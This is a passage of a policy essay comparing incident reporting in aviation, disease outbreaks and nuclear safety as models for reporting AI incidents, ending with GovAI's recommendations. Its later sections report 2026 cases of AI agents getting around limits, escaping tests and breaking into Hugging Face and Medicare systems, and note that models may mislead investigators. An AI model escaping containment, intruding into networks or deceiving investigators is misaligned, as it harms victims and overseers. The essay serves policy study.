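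National courts and prosecutors therefore decide how much protection the promise gives. In June 1995 an Ansett New Zealand aircraft hit a hillside, killing four people. The police won access to the cockpit voice recording in court and prosecuted the captain for manslaughter. A jury acquitted him in 2001. In the Netherlands, prosecutors charged three air traffic controllers over a near-collision on a runway at Amsterdam in December 1998, in which nobody was hurt. Incident reports from Dutch controllers then reportedly fell by about half.

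The Dutch case shows how quickly a single prosecution can discourage people from reporting the minor incidents that a reporting system depends on. It doesn't prove that prosecutors should never get involved. Victims have a legitimate interest in seeing reckless people punished, and a blanket promise of secrecy would protect those people too.

### A warning that stayed inside one airline

On 1 December 1974, the crew of TWA Flight 514 misunderstood an air traffic controller's clearance as they approached Dulles airport, near Washington. They descended to 1,800 feet too early and flew into a mountain in Virginia, killing all 92 people on board.

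Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake on the same approach and narrowly missed the mountain. *Early Warning*, a history of confidential reporting, attributes their escape to good weather, which let them see the ground. The TWA crew were in cloud. The United pilots told their company, which issued a cautionary notice to its own pilots (Jackman, 2016, *NASA's ASRS Marking 40 Years*), but no system existed for passing the warning on to TWA.

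United does not seem to have been hiding anything. It had a good internal reporting system and no routine for telling competitors.

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the American regulator, started its own reporting programme in the spring of 1975. It promised not to use reports against the people who filed them, but pilots were wary of confessing to the agency that could suspend their licences. Reynard explains in *The Acquisition and Use of Incident Data* that the FAA therefore asked the space agency NASA to take over, because NASA knew about aviation and had no power to punish anyone. The Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) opened on 15 April 1976, and the FAA paid for it.

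### What happens to a pilot's report

Suppose an airline pilot mishears an instruction and descends 700 feet below the assigned altitude. No other aircraft is near, and the pilot climbs back. The FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021) and Reynard's account describe what happens next if the pilot reports the error.

1. The pilot sends NASA a form, online or by post, within 10 days.
2. NASA staff check whether the report describes a crime or an accident. If it does, they forward it to the authorities with the pilot's name attached.
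3. Otherwise, an analyst who knows that kind of flying reads it and may phone the pilot for details.
4. NASA stamps the strip of the form that carries the pilot's name and returns it as a receipt. It keeps no copy.
5. Analysts remove anything else that could identify the people or companies involved. They may send an alert to whoever can fix the problem, and many reports go into a public database.

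The pilot needs the receipt if the FAA learns of the descent from someone else, such as the controller. The FAA can still record a violation, but it will not fine the pilot or suspend their licence if the mistake was inadvertent and did not involve a crime, an accident or a lack of competence. The pilot must also have had no violation in the previous five years.

Reynard, who directed the system, distinguishes two kinds of protection. "Use immunity" keeps the FAA from using the report as evidence, and "transactional immunity" spares the pilot the penalty. He thought a reporting system could work without transactional immunity but needed use immunity. The FAA tightened the penalty waiver in 1979 after a dispute over whether it was too generous, and the system kept operating. As of 2021, the FAA knew of no breach of confidentiality under NASA's management.

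According to NASA (2026), the system usually receives more than 10,000 reports a month and has received over 2.3 million in total. In February 2026 it received 8,846, a little over half of them from airline and air taxi pilots, and issued 36 alerts. Most reports therefore lead to no immediate alert, but Reynard found that reports that looked trivial individually could point to a serious problem when analysts read them together.

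### Why reports don't give a rate

The number of reports is a poor guide to the number of incidents. Suppose there are 500 altitude mistakes in one year and pilots report 20% of them, or 100. The next year, after a publicity campaign, there are 300 mistakes and pilots report half of them, or 150. Reports have risen by 50% even though mistakes have fallen by 40%.

The FAA warns users of the database about this. Nobody verifies most of the reports, people's willingness to file varies between professions, and some file mainly to reduce their own culpability. The FAA therefore generally advises against using the data to identify trends, but considers them very effective for identifying hazards. Aviation has this problem even though officials know fairly precisely how many flights there are. With AI agents, outsiders usually have the further problem of not knowing how many runs there were.

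### What pooled flight data can do

Flight recorders capture details that employees may forget or leave out of their safety reports. Since 2007, the Aviation Safety Information Analysis and Sharing (ASIAS) programme has combined recorder data from many airlines with their employees' reports. MITRE, a non-profit research organisation, runs the analysis. An airline can see, for example, how often its aircraft approach a particular runway too fast, and compare this with the combined figure for other airlines without learning which rival does worst. According to the American road safety agency (NHTSA, 2016), 45 airlines belonged by 2016, and the data came from operators responsible for 99% of US commercial airline operations.

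ASIAS works closely with the Commercial Aviation Safety Team, in which the government, airlines and manufacturers choose safety measures together. The team grew out of a crisis of confidence after several crashes in 1996. *A Stellar CAST* (Matthews, 2007) recounts that a White House commission set a goal in February 1997 of cutting the fatal accident rate by 80% within ten years. According to the FAA's *Out Front on Airline Safety*, fatality risk fell by 83% between 1998 and 2008.

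Fatality risk depends on the share of people on board who die, so a crash that kills everyone counts as one planeload and a crash that kills a quarter counts as 0.25. The Commercial Aviation Safety Team's *2000–2022 Fatality Risk Pareto* (2023) puts the total for 65 American accidents at 13.9 planeloads. With a total this small, one or two crashes can change a decade's result considerably.

Sharing probably contributed to the 83% fall, but pooled flight data can't have contributed much, because ASIAS began only a year before the period ended. In its early years the team relied mainly on studying past accidents, so published investigations may have contributed more. Aircraft also improved. By 2005 American airliners had to carry equipment that warns pilots when they are about to fly into the ground. Such a warning would plausibly have saved TWA 514. IATA's measure of worldwide fatality risk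 fell by about 75% between 2005 and 2025, including in countries with nothing like ASIAS. NASA accepts that the number of accidents its system has prevented is "unknowable".

### The reports nobody acted on

On 29 January 2025 an army helicopter collided with an airliner approaching Reagan National Airport in Washington, killing all 67 people on the two aircraft. US airlines had gone nearly 16 years without a disaster on that scale.

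There had been many warnings. Sisak and Kessler's *Pilots have reported repeated close calls similar to fatal collision* found nearly a dozen similar near misses at the airport in the public database. In one, the previous May, a helicopter had passed about 300 feet below an airliner. Other data were more systematic. Flying, an aviation magazine, reported more than 15,000 close encounters between helicopters and commercial aircraft there from October 2021 to December 2024. The Aviationist's *NTSB Issues Preliminary Report on Potomac River Mid-Air Collision* (2025) reports that a helicopter triggered an airliner's collision alarm at least once a month from 2011 to 2024.

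The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates American accidents independently of the FAA, published its final report within a year. *Midair Collision over the Potomac River* (2026) criticises both the FAA and the army for failing to share and analyse safety data proactively. The NTSB put much of the blame on the FAA, which had placed a helicopter route close to a runway's approach path and failed to review the data or act on earlier recommendations. According to FedScoop, the army was unaware of some of the risks because it did not monitor its helicopters' flight data.

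Pilots had filed reports, and the confidentiality rules had worked, but nobody had a clear duty to turn the reports into a decision to move the route. NTSB (2026) has since asked the FAA to define a close encounter objectively, publish a database of such encounters and promptly tell those involved. The last request matters because a helicopter crew may not know how close they came to an airliner.

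### The 737 MAX

The worst recent failure involved a manufacturer. On 29 October 2018 a Lion Air Boeing 737 MAX crashed into the sea off Indonesia, killing 189 people. On 10 March 2019 an Ethiopian Airlines MAX crashed soon after take-off, killing 157. In both cases, software called MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down because a single faulty sensor indicated that the aircraft was climbing too steeply.

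Airline pilots could hardly have reported concerns about MCAS before the first crash, because Boeing had left it out of their manuals. Boeing had also made the software more powerful during development without properly informing the FAA officials who decided how much training pilots needed. In a 2021 settlement with the Justice Department, the company admitted that two of its technical pilots had deceived those officials. More training would have made the MAX less attractive to airlines considering a rival Airbus model, so Boeing had a strong commercial reason to play down the change.

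The evening before the Lion Air crash, a different crew had the same fault on the same aircraft. A third pilot travelling in the cockpit helped them find the switches that disabled the automatic movement, and they landed safely in Jakarta. The crew left the stall warning and their use of the switches out of the aircraft's log. Engineers worked on the aircraft overnight, and the next crew took off without knowing how the previous crew had dealt with the fault. The Indonesian investigators concluded that the earlier flight was a serious incident that should have been investigated.

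Indonesia published its preliminary report on time. By December 2018 the FAA had estimated in an internal analysis that, without a fix, the fault could cause about 15 more fatal crashes over the fleet's lifetime. The FAA still let the aircraft fly while Boeing worked on new software, and the second crash came three months later. The regulator had learned of the danger through prompt reporting, but that was not enough to make it ground a major American product.

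### When the investigator has an interest

The Ethiopian crash also led to a dispute over the investigation, which Ethiopia ran even though its government owned the airline. Ethiopia's final report, in December 2022, concentrated on the aircraft. The NTSB agreed that MCAS was central but thought the report neglected the crew's performance and gave the wrong cause for the sensor's failure. It published its objections itself, complaining that Ethiopia had not attached them properly to the report. The United States also had an interest in the findings, as the home of Boeing and the FAA.

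In January 2020, Iranian forces shot down a Ukrainian airliner near Tehran, killing all 176 people on board. Iran denied it for three days. Annex 13 still put Iran in charge of the investigation because the aircraft had come down there. Iran's final report blamed human error. Canada and Ukraine, which had both lost citizens, objected that the report didn't explain how the error could have happened.

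The rules still have some value despite these disputes. Other countries could take part in the investigations and comment, so outsiders learned what the disagreement was about. The EU's AI Act gives no other company or country a comparable right to see the evidence.

### How far AI resembles aviation

Airlines have good reasons to share safety data with each other. Hundreds of them fly the same few types of aircraft, so a part that cracks at one airline is probably a danger at many others. A crash at any airline also frightens passengers away from flying in general. Knowing how another airline's pilots misread a chart does not help an airline sell tickets. In the sharing game, the sender would therefore lose almost nothing from its rival's gain.

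AI developers build their own models, keep the designs secret and may win customers when a rival fails. They differ less from airlines in their tests and safeguards, where two developers can make the same mistake, just as two airlines can misread the same badly drawn chart.

A frontier developer may have more in common with Boeing than with an airline. Both design complex products that outsiders can't fully inspect and race against a few powerful competitors. The 737 MAX is therefore more worrying as a precedent than the ASRS is reassuring, because the reporting systems worked worst when a manufacturer had information it wanted to hide.

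Aviation also has an advantage over AI in physical evidence. No one can hide the loss of an airliner, and the law requires airliners to carry recorders built to survive a crash, so investigators can check a company's account against the recordings. After an AI incident, they would usually have only the developer's own logs.

The ASRS also protects individuals. A pilot fears losing a licence, and the FAA can promise not to suspend it. An AI engineer has no licence and is more likely to fear their employer, whose actions a reporting agency cannot control in the same way. A confidential report might still hide the engineer's identity, even if readers recognised the company. But if only six people had seen the problem, their manager could probably guess who wrote the report.

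## Disease outbreaks: the price of reporting first

A country that reports a new disease has almost no protection from punishment, whereas a pilot who reports a mistake to NASA has some. Other governments may shut out the country's people and goods within days, even if it did nothing wrong. The rules on reporting outbreaks bind nearly every country, so they are a good test of how much a legal duty can achieve when reporting honestly harms the country that does it.

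### From SARS to the 2005 rules

In November 2002, health officials in the southern Chinese province of Guangdong told the health ministry in Beijing about a cluster of unusual pneumonia cases. China did not report the outbreak to the World Health Organization (WHO) until February 2003, after rumours had reached WHO from elsewhere. Later that month, an infected doctor from Guangdong spent one night at a Hong Kong hotel. According to *Incentives for surveillance and reporting of infectious disease outbreaks* (Malani and Laxminarayan, 2007), the doctor infected at least 16 people who visited the same floor, including a tourist from Toronto, a flight attendant from Singapore and a businessman who travelled on to Vietnam. The disease, SARS, infected about 8,000 people and killed about 800.

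The world was fortunate that SARS did not spread more easily, because China took about three months to tell WHO about it. By comparison, plans for containing a deadly influenza depended on recognising human-to-human spread within about three weeks of the first case, according to Resources' *The Right Combination of Carrots and Sticks*.

China's silence about SARS broke no international rule, because the International Health Regulations then covered only three diseases. The Regulations date from 1969 and originally covered six, but by 1981 governments had cut the list to cholera, plague and yellow fever, as PAHO's *International Health Regulations (2005)* (2024) explains. Governments asked for a thorough revision in 1995, but it moved slowly until SARS made it urgent. They adopted the new Regulations in May 2005, and these took effect in June 2007. The new Regulations cover any event that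 might become an international health emergency, whatever its cause, and they bind 196 countries, according to WHO's *International Health Regulations*.

### Four questions, two yeses

Each country must have a national contact point that WHO can reach at all hours. Countries must always notify WHO of four diseases: smallpox, polio from the wild virus, SARS, and human influenza of a new subtype. For any other event, officials work through four questions, which WHO's *Notification to States Parties of amendments to the International Health Regulations (2005)* (2024) sets out. If the answer to any two is yes, the country must notify WHO within 24 hours of the assessment.

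The table applies the questions to the pneumonia cases in the Chinese city of Wuhan at the end of 2019.

| Question | What the evidence showed by 31 December | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Is the public health impact serious? | The city had announced 27 cases of pneumonia, some of them severe | Probably yes |
| Is the event unusual or unexpected? | Nobody had officially identified the cause, and one patient had not responded to the usual treatments | Yes |
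| Is there a significant risk of international spread? | A husband and son were ill although only the wife had been to the suspected market; Wuhan has an international airport | Probably yes |
| Is there a significant risk of travel or trade restrictions? | SARS had led to both | Probably yes |

The event therefore qualified without proof that the disease passed between people. The fourth question is clever because a government's fear of a travel ban, which tempts it to stay silent, also counts as one of the two "yes" answers that oblige it to report.

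Countries must also be able to assess urgent reports within 48 hours. If the clock started when Wuhan's health commission sent urgent notices to the city's hospitals on 30 December, the 48 hours for assessment and the 24 hours for notification would have run out on 2 January. But the 48-hour limit is a standard for a country's health system and isn't in the article on notification. India, the United States, New Zealand, Russia and Malaysia proposed adding it to that article (WHO, 2023), but the text that governments adopted in 2024 left it out. A government can therefore delay notification by taking longer to assess a report.

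Politics can also delay a technical notice. Britain's contact point seeks approval from the health department before sending one, even for diseases that are always notifiable, according to the UK government's *International Health Regulations 2005 UK National Focal Point communications protocol*.

The biggest change from the older rules is that WHO can act on news stories, rumours or another country's information without waiting for the government concerned to report. WHO can ask that government to verify the information, and the government then has 24 hours to reply with whatever it knows. If the government refuses WHO's offer to help assess the event and the risk is large enough, WHO can tell other countries what it has learned.

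A country that reports an outbreak first gets slightly better treatment, because WHO generally may not share its notification with other governments until conditions such as confirmed international spread or a declared emergency are met. Information from the press does not have the same protection. This reward is fairly weak, though, and there is no penalty for staying silent. One Health Trust (2011), a research institute, writes that warnings "continue to depend on the self-interest of nations".

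### January 2020

WHO learned of the Wuhan outbreak on 31 December 2019 by three routes, none of which was a notification from the Chinese government. *COVID-19* (2021), a review by the Independent Panel for Pandemic Preparedness and Response that WHO's member states had requested, describes all three. Taiwan's disease control agency saw media reports and emailed WHO. ProMED, a website that tracks outbreaks, posted a machine translation of a Chinese news story. WHO's office in China noticed a public bulletin from Wuhan's health commission. The story ProMED translated was published because hospital notices had leaked online the day before, according to the Congressional Research Service's *COVID-19 and China*.

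WHO asked China for information on 1 January and formally requested verification on 3 January, the day Chinese officials briefed it on 44 cases. The South China Morning Post reports that WHO made another request on 2 January, and that WHO's emergencies director, Michael Ryan, said China had responded immediately when asked to verify. Whether China met the 24-hour limit depends on which request the limit is counted from. WHO alerted every government on 5 January, six days after the hospital notices, which was very fast compared with SARS.

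The more important details came out more slowly. The Wuhan Institute of Virology had sequenced nearly all of the virus's genome by 2 January, but no complete sequence was public until 11 January. The next day, the authorities closed the Shanghai laboratory that had released it, for "rectification". Chinese experts did not publicly confirm human-to-human transmission until 20 January. By then, Wuhan police had reprimanded Li Wenliang, an eye doctor who had warned colleagues in a private chat. The Regulations put duties on governments but do not protect a doctor who is the first to notice an outbreak.

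WHO then had to decide whether to declare an international emergency, its highest level of alert. Its expert committee met on 22 and 23 January and was split. The Independent Panel thinks the outbreak probably met the criteria by then. WHO declared the emergency on 30 January, when there were 98 cases in 18 countries outside China. Most governments still did very little until March. The panel calls February 2020 "a lost month" and thinks that waiting seemed to governments to have fewer downsides than acting on uncertain evidence.

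China's delays therefore explain only part of the failure. Health Policy Watch's *Lacking Resources & Authority, WHO Was Too Slow To Act Against COVID-19* reports that Chinese officials called the panel's earlier criticism unfair because it covered days when they were still trying to understand the virus. Their complaint is reasonable for the first week, since the panel itself praises the diligence of Wuhan's doctors. The nine days between the first near-complete genome sequence and the first public one are harder to excuse.

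The Independent Panel for Pandemic Preparedness and Response complains that news, gossip and genetic data spread online almost instantly, while the official process moved step by step through verification and confidentiality rules. Its *Second report on progress* (2021) adds that a growing majority of alerts reach WHO through news or social media, and that countries have too little incentive to cooperate.

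The emergency committee had recommended no travel restrictions, but by 23 March 2020, 174 countries, territories and areas had imposed some, as *Canada's response to international travel during COVID-19 pandemic* notes. Scholars disagree about whether the restrictions broke the Regulations.

### What happened to South Africa

On 24 November 2021, South Africa reported a new variant of the COVID-19 virus to WHO. Laboratories there and in Botswana had found it in samples only about two weeks old. South African scientists described the variant publicly on 25 November, and that evening Britain announced a ban on flights from South Africa and five of its neighbours. On 26 November, WHO named the variant Omicron, and the United States and the European Union announced restrictions on travel from southern Africa.

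South Africa's foreign ministry complained that the country was being punished for its skill in detecting variants quickly. South African researchers also warned that the loss of flights could leave them short of the chemicals they needed for sequencing. Dutch scientists soon found Omicron in samples taken on 19 and 23 November, so the variant had reached Europe before South Africa reported it. Britain lifted its travel restrictions on 15 December, when Omicron was already spreading widely there, and the United States followed on 31 December.

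The governments that closed their borders had some reason to worry. Omicron had an alarming number of mutations, nobody yet knew how well vaccines would work against it, and a few weeks' delay could have let more people get a booster dose. But the bans targeted the region that had reported the variant more than the places where travellers were carrying it. They covered several countries that had not reported it, but not European countries where it was already present.

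The Regulations gave South Africa little recourse. A country that turns travellers away must give WHO its public health reasons within 48 hours. WHO can ask it to reconsider but can't make it lift the ban. After 2024, an affected country can also ask WHO's director-general to arrange talks, but this seems unlikely to help much when flights stop overnight.

Any health minister deciding whether to announce a new variant will probably remember what happened to South Africa. But one episode can't show how many governments have since delayed a report, and South Africa itself kept publishing sequences.

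### When a government will report anyway

*Incentives for Reporting Infectious Disease Outbreaks* (Malani and Laxminarayan, 2011) treats the decision to report as a signalling game in which a government has private but imperfect evidence of an outbreak. Reporting may bring medical help but also trade sanctions. Silence may avoid the sanctions but makes a serious epidemic more likely.

In a simplified example with invented numbers, a government that reports an outbreak loses 10 units of trade and gets medical help worth 4, for a net loss of 6. If it stays silent, it gets no help and loses the trade only if somebody else exposes the outbreak. With a 30% chance of exposure, it loses 3 on average by staying silent, so it doesn't report. It would report if the chance of exposure were above 60%, or if the value of the help doubled to 8, which would reduce the net loss from reporting to 2.

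Some sanctions can encourage reporting. Suppose trading partners suspect that countries reporting no outbreaks are hiding them, and cut trade with those countries by 5 units. A country that hides an outbreak now loses 10 units if it is discovered and 5 if it isn't, which averages 6.5 with a 30% chance of discovery. A country that reports loses 6, so reporting is now the better choice.

Better laboratories may not make governments more open, because a report based on a reliable test is more convincing and trading partners react to it more strongly. If the loss of trade rises from 10 to 14, a government loses 10 by reporting and 4.2 by staying silent, which makes silence more attractive than before. This is roughly what happened to South Africa, whose scientists' work was so good that other governments acted on it within a day.

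Malani and Laxminarayan find that informal surveillance, through news reports and rumours, is less likely to discourage disclosure because the government doesn't produce these reports and can't easily suppress them. The leak in Wuhan fits this finding well. Once the hospital notices were online, Chinese officials had much less to gain by keeping quiet about the outbreak, though they could still hold back the details.

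Some evidence suggests that governments respond to these incentives. Laxminarayan, Reif and Malani (2014), in *Incentives for Reporting Disease Outbreaks*, studied meningitis reports. In 1988, new vaccination requirements for pilgrims to Mecca made reporting an outbreak more troublesome for a country. Countries then reported less, especially those that had previously recorded relatively few cases. After 1996, when an international scheme began supplying vaccine, reporting rose among countries that had previously reported no outbreaks.

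These are only associations, and huge meningitis epidemics in Africa in 1996 could account for some of the extra reports. But the two changes pushed in opposite directions, and reporting moved as the model predicts both times. Laxminarayan and colleagues conclude that incentives probably matter more in the long run than help with surveillance. One Health Trust also warns that tying subsidies to reporting gives countries a further reason to cut back their own surveillance.

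### Viruses in exchange for vaccines

Other countries can learn of an outbreak from a report, but scientists need samples of the virus, or its genetic sequence, to make tests and vaccines. For decades, laboratories sent influenza samples to WHO's network free of charge. Companies used the samples to develop vaccines, and rich countries bought most of the doses.

Indonesia stopped sending samples of H5N1 bird flu around the start of 2007, when it had recorded more human deaths from the virus than any other country. Its health minister, Siti Fadilah Supari, objected that an Australian company had developed a vaccine from an Indonesian strain without asking. Indonesians probably could not have afforded enough of it in a pandemic. Critics replied that withholding the samples made it harder to track a virus that could kill millions, including Indonesians. The dispute took a long time to settle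 because both sides were right.

In May 2011, WHO's members adopted the Pandemic Influenza Preparedness Framework, under which countries share influenza viruses that could cause a pandemic through an international network. Companies that use the network pay half its running costs, about $28 million a year, and sign contracts promising help in a pandemic. A vaccine maker might promise to donate at least 10% of its output to WHO as it produces it, or to reserve that much at an affordable price. No influenza pandemic has tested these promises yet, so they are harder to verify than the payments, which companies make every year.

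The H5N1 dispute also led to GISAID, a database that scientists launched in 2008. GenBank, the American public database, lets anyone download a sequence anonymously. GISAID requires users to identify themselves, credit the laboratory that supplied the data and try to collaborate with it, and forbids them to pass the data on. These terms made many laboratories more willing to share sequences before publishing, and during the COVID-19 pandemic GISAID became the main collection of the virus's sequences.

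GISAID's control over access has caused trouble. In March 2023, international researchers found genetic data from the Wuhan market that Chinese scientists had uploaded to the database, including traces of animals that might have carried the virus. GISAID temporarily suspended the researchers' access, accusing them of breaking its terms, which they denied. Reporting in the journal *Science* that spring raised wider questions about who ran the database and how they made decisions. Rules that protect contributors need somebody to enforce them, and users may have nowhere to appeal if whoever enforces them acts unfairly.

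### The bargain in late 2026

Governments amended the Regulations in June 2024. The changes took effect in September 2025 and, as of April 2026, applied to 182 of the 196 parties. They create a higher level of alarm, the "pandemic emergency", and specifically list clusters of severe respiratory disease with an unknown cause as events to assess. If a government refuses WHO's help and the risk is large, the rules now say WHO "should" share what it knows with other countries, rather than that it "may". The amendments also set up a mechanism to find money for poorer countries' health systems. They add no penalty for failing to report, so governments have tried to make reporting more worthwhile.

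The United States rejected the amendments in July 2025 and completed its withdrawal from WHO in January 2026. It can still warn WHO about an outbreak, and would often want to. But WHO has lost its largest funder, and other countries can rely less on WHO to alert them to an outbreak that starts in the United States.

The WHO Pandemic Agreement, which member states adopted on 20 May 2025, extends the influenza bargain to other diseases. During a pandemic emergency, participating manufacturers are meant to offer WHO 20% of their vaccines, treatments and tests as they make them, at least half of that as donations. Countries can't sign the Agreement until they finish an annex on sharing pathogens and the benefits from them.

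Countries negotiating the pathogen access and benefit-sharing (PABS) annex missed their May 2026 deadline and gave themselves another year. *PABS Annex to the WHO Pandemic Agreement* (Buder, 2026) compares the two main proposals. The Africa Group would let the countries that supply samples keep control of the samples and raw data, and would bind users early with contracts. The European Union would connect existing laboratories and databases under shared rules, with more flexible access. The EU and other industrialised countries worry that strict contracts at the research stage would slow scientists down and burden small companies.

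Developing countries fear that without contracts they will hand over viruses and then wait for vaccines. More than 80 states submitted draft contracts in December 2025, and nearly every regional bloc stressed the need for contracts when talks resumed in September, according to Cullinan (2026), in *Developing Countries Unite Over Need For Binding Contracts With Pharma*. Negotiators had not settled which pathogens the annex should cover. They were still discussing whether to leave out influenza viruses, according to Ramakrishnan (2026), in *WHO Member States proceed carefully with PABS negotiations*.

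France's global health ambassador, Anne-Claire Amprou, joined the leadership of the talks in November (Cullinan, 2026, *Seasoned French Diplomat Returns To Lead Pandemic Annex Talks*). That round also ended without a deal. WHO's *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex* (2026) gives May 2027 as the new target.

Love (2026), in *WHO PABS Annex Negotiations*, thinks the approach relies on weak leverage, because a company that dislikes one country's terms can often get the same pathogen or sequence from another, and it may be impossible to prove which sequence led to which vaccine. Love would impose the obligations when companies seek approval to sell a product, since governments control that step. This seems easier to enforce, but the countries that most need vaccines are often not the markets companies most want to enter.

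### A travel ban for AI

Suppose a developer tells foreign governments that one of its AI agents escaped a test and got into a bank's network. The closest equivalent to a travel ban would be an order to stop using the company's models, or a block on its services until inspectors were satisfied. The developer would lose revenue, but so would hospitals and small businesses that relied on its products. Rivals with the same flaw would gain customers as long as they kept quiet. Blocking every AI company from the same country would repeat the mistake of banning travel from South Africa's neighbours.

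The comparison is unfair to South Africa in one respect, because nobody there designed Omicron, whereas an AI developer builds its agent, chooses the safeguards and runs the test. Some loss after an incident is a reasonable incentive for developers to be more careful. But a loss that depends on reporting is a problem, because a company can avoid it by hiding the incident.

A restriction on AI could also be much narrower than a travel ban. If a fault affects one version of a model only when it has internet access, a regulator could suspend that use until the developer fixes the fault. Governments had no such option with Omicron. Being able to target the fault makes a temporary suspension easier to defend while the danger continues, but it also weakens the case for blocking the whole company after the danger has ended.

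An equivalent of medical aid is harder to find. A country with an outbreak wants help because its own people are ill, but a developer may suffer very little from damage to someone else's network. The developer might value the victim's logs or help tracing copies of an agent, but probably not enough to offset a lawsuit. Few taxpayers would support paying a very rich company to report that its software had broken into a bank.

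Rewards make more sense for those who supply evidence of a problem they didn't cause. Under Singapore's proposed pilot, for example, a hospital could report that an AI assistant kept trying to order the wrong drug. In return it might get a free repair and an engineer's help, much as a country that shares a virus hopes to get vaccines. Love's objection would apply here too. If hundreds of hospitals have seen the same failure, the developer doesn't need any one hospital's records, so no single hospital can demand much for them.

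Malani and Laxminarayan's point about suspicion may apply to AI better than aid does. If agents escape as often as some researchers believe, a frontier developer that reports no incidents all year has either been very lucky or is withholding them. Large customers and insurers could treat the lack of reports as a warning sign and ask for an audit, or insurers could charge more. A developer could respond by filing many trivial reports, so customers and insurers would have to read the reports as well as count them.

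## Which features could be carried over to AI

None of the older reporting systems would fit AI unchanged, because each relies on conditions that AI only partly shares. The table compares the three fields with AI on six of those conditions.

| Question | Nuclear accidents | Aviation | Disease outbreaks | AI incidents | Closest match for AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Can outsiders detect the event? | Usually, once radiation crosses a border | Crashes always, near misses only sometimes | Often, through travellers, leaks and news | Sometimes, but several victims noticed nothing | Aviation's near misses |
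| Does anything protect the reporter? | Little protects governments; plant operators can share in confidence | Pilots can avoid penalties for honest mistakes | Very little, as South Africa found | Very little | Disease outbreaks |
| Who receives the report? | The IAEA and countries at risk | NASA for near misses, investigators for crashes | WHO | Different authorities in different places, and often nobody | None |
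| What does the reporter gain? | Technical help | A possible waiver of the penalty | Medical help, sometimes vaccines | Some goodwill | Disease outbreaks, without the aid |
| What does silence cost? | Embarrassment if foreign detectors find the release | The pilot loses the waiver | Possibly a worse epidemic at home | A fine, if a law covers the event and someone finds out | Nuclear accidents whose fallout stays at home |
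| Do participants compete over the same information? | Power companies hardly, armed forces a lot | Airlines hardly, manufacturers a lot | More over samples than over warnings | A lot over model designs, much less over faulty tests | Aircraft manufacturers |

An AI breakout can be as hard to detect as a pilot's near miss, but a company that admits to one can expect to be penalized, as countries often are when they report a new disease. This gives companies a reason to hide breakouts. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) surveys the literature and finds scholars fairly optimistic about borrowing domestic safety rules from nuclear power. One good reason for optimism is that AI incidents mostly start inside companies, and a government can fine a company or demand its records, which neither the IAEA nor WHO can do to a government.

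The easiest features to copy would be the nuclear treaty's list of emergency contacts and its rule that governments send what they know and add the rest later. WHO's power to act on rumours and demand an answer within 24 hours would also suit AI, since outsiders exposed several of the 2026 incidents.

Aviation's confidential reporting is harder to carry over to AI. Wei and Heim's *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* describes an attempt to copy it for American railways, with NASA running the system as it does for aviation. Only 23 of 800 railway companies took part, and some of those later left because they thought it ineffective. Half a dozen AI developers should be easier to sign up than 800 railways. But the FAA runs some of its other reporting programmes with labour unions, which barely exist in AI.

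Judged on the same six questions, the EU's rules do best on consequences for failing to report but poorly on protecting companies that do report, because the office that reads a candid report can also fine the company that sent it. California's law makes clear who receives reports but covers very few events. The US federal guidance covers near misses but gives companies little reason to report them. The planned US-China channel would serve part of the nuclear treaty's purpose, but only for those two countries. None of these gives the victim a right to a prompt warning.

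### GovAI's seven recommendations

Zaheed Kara's September 2026 brief for GovAI, which criticised the EU's rules, also covers the American state laws. It makes seven recommendations, and the events of 2026 offer a reason for each:

1. Make companies report near misses. OpenAI's agents were already getting around limits in May, so a report then could have prompted questions about six weeks before they broke into Hugging Face.
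2. Cover training, evaluation and internal use. Most of the known breakouts happened in tests. *A proposal for an incident regime that tracks and counters threats* (2025) would make reporting compulsory for national security reasons, but only after deployment, so it would probably have missed many of them.
3. Require independent investigations of sufficiently serious incidents and near misses. OpenAI let outsiders investigate the Hugging Face breach, but the agreed terms left out its safeguards and its own response.
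4. Make it easier to tell whose agent did something. Hugging Face found the name of an OpenAI server in its evidence, but Australia did not know that anyone had got in.
5. Specify which data developers must keep. OpenAI found the Medicare intrusion in records that were about two months old. A company that deleted its test logs after 30 days would have found nothing.
6. Pilot safe harbours for early, candid reports. A pilot would show whether companies really do report more before lawmakers make the protection permanent.
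7. Require plans to fix failures, check that companies carry them out, and share the lessons. In July OpenAI blocked one route to the internet and restarted its tests, and the agents were back online about a day later.

Keeping data seems the most urgent feature to carry over, because nobody can investigate an incident from logs that no longer exist. It also reveals nothing to competitors. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) offers a starting point for deciding what to keep. It traces an agent's failure to three sources: the system itself, including its training data; its circumstances, such as the tools it could use or a malicious instruction it read; and its mistakes, such as misreading a request. It also specifies the logs an investigator would need to tell which of these applied. Keeping every log would mean storing many private conversations, so lawmakers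 should probably start with test logs.

Several scholars also support independent investigation. CSET, a Georgetown University think tank, proposed a dedicated agency in 2024. *Beyond Training* (2026) endorses the legal scholar Chatzipanagiotis's argument that the EU should follow aviation by creating independent investigators and separating reporting from liability.

Staffing such an agency would be difficult. *From Incidents to Insights* (Richards, Benn and Zilka, 2025) points out that AI incidents, unlike plane crashes, happen across many industries. An agency might need to understand both hospitals and banks. Many of the people who understand frontier models work, or used to work, for the companies it would investigate. Matias and Zhang therefore want strong standards on conflicts of interest. They add that training can give models an incentive to mislead investigators, so a model's own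 account of an incident is weak evidence.

The United States has tried something similar for hacking. Its Cyber Safety Review Board published a sharply critical report on Microsoft's security in 2024, but it could not compel anyone to give evidence. The Trump administration dismissed its members in January 2025. An AI board would need the legal power to compel evidence and some protection from being closed down.

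### Compulsory or confidential

Compulsory reporting can change how companies behave. Wei and Heim cite a study of American laws that make companies report data breaches to state attorneys general. The laws reduced identity theft complaints by 10.1% on average, possibly because companies became more careful.

Supporters of voluntary systems reply that people are more candid with an agency that can't punish them. Companies that fear a lawsuit may also keep fewer records, which makes their reports less useful.

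A law can require companies to report incidents and also limit who reads the reports. It is harder to use a report both to learn from an incident and to punish the company. Wei and Heim find that few systems do both well, and suggest that governments may need a separate system for each. An AI developer could send its full account to an agency that cannot fine it. The regulator would get the basic facts and gather its own evidence if it suspected wrongdoing.

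### One system or several

Separate reporting systems can easily create extra paperwork. In the US, 22 federal agencies had at least 45 requirements for reporting cyber incidents by 2023, and some duplicated each other. A developer shouldn't have to work out which agency to call during an emergency.

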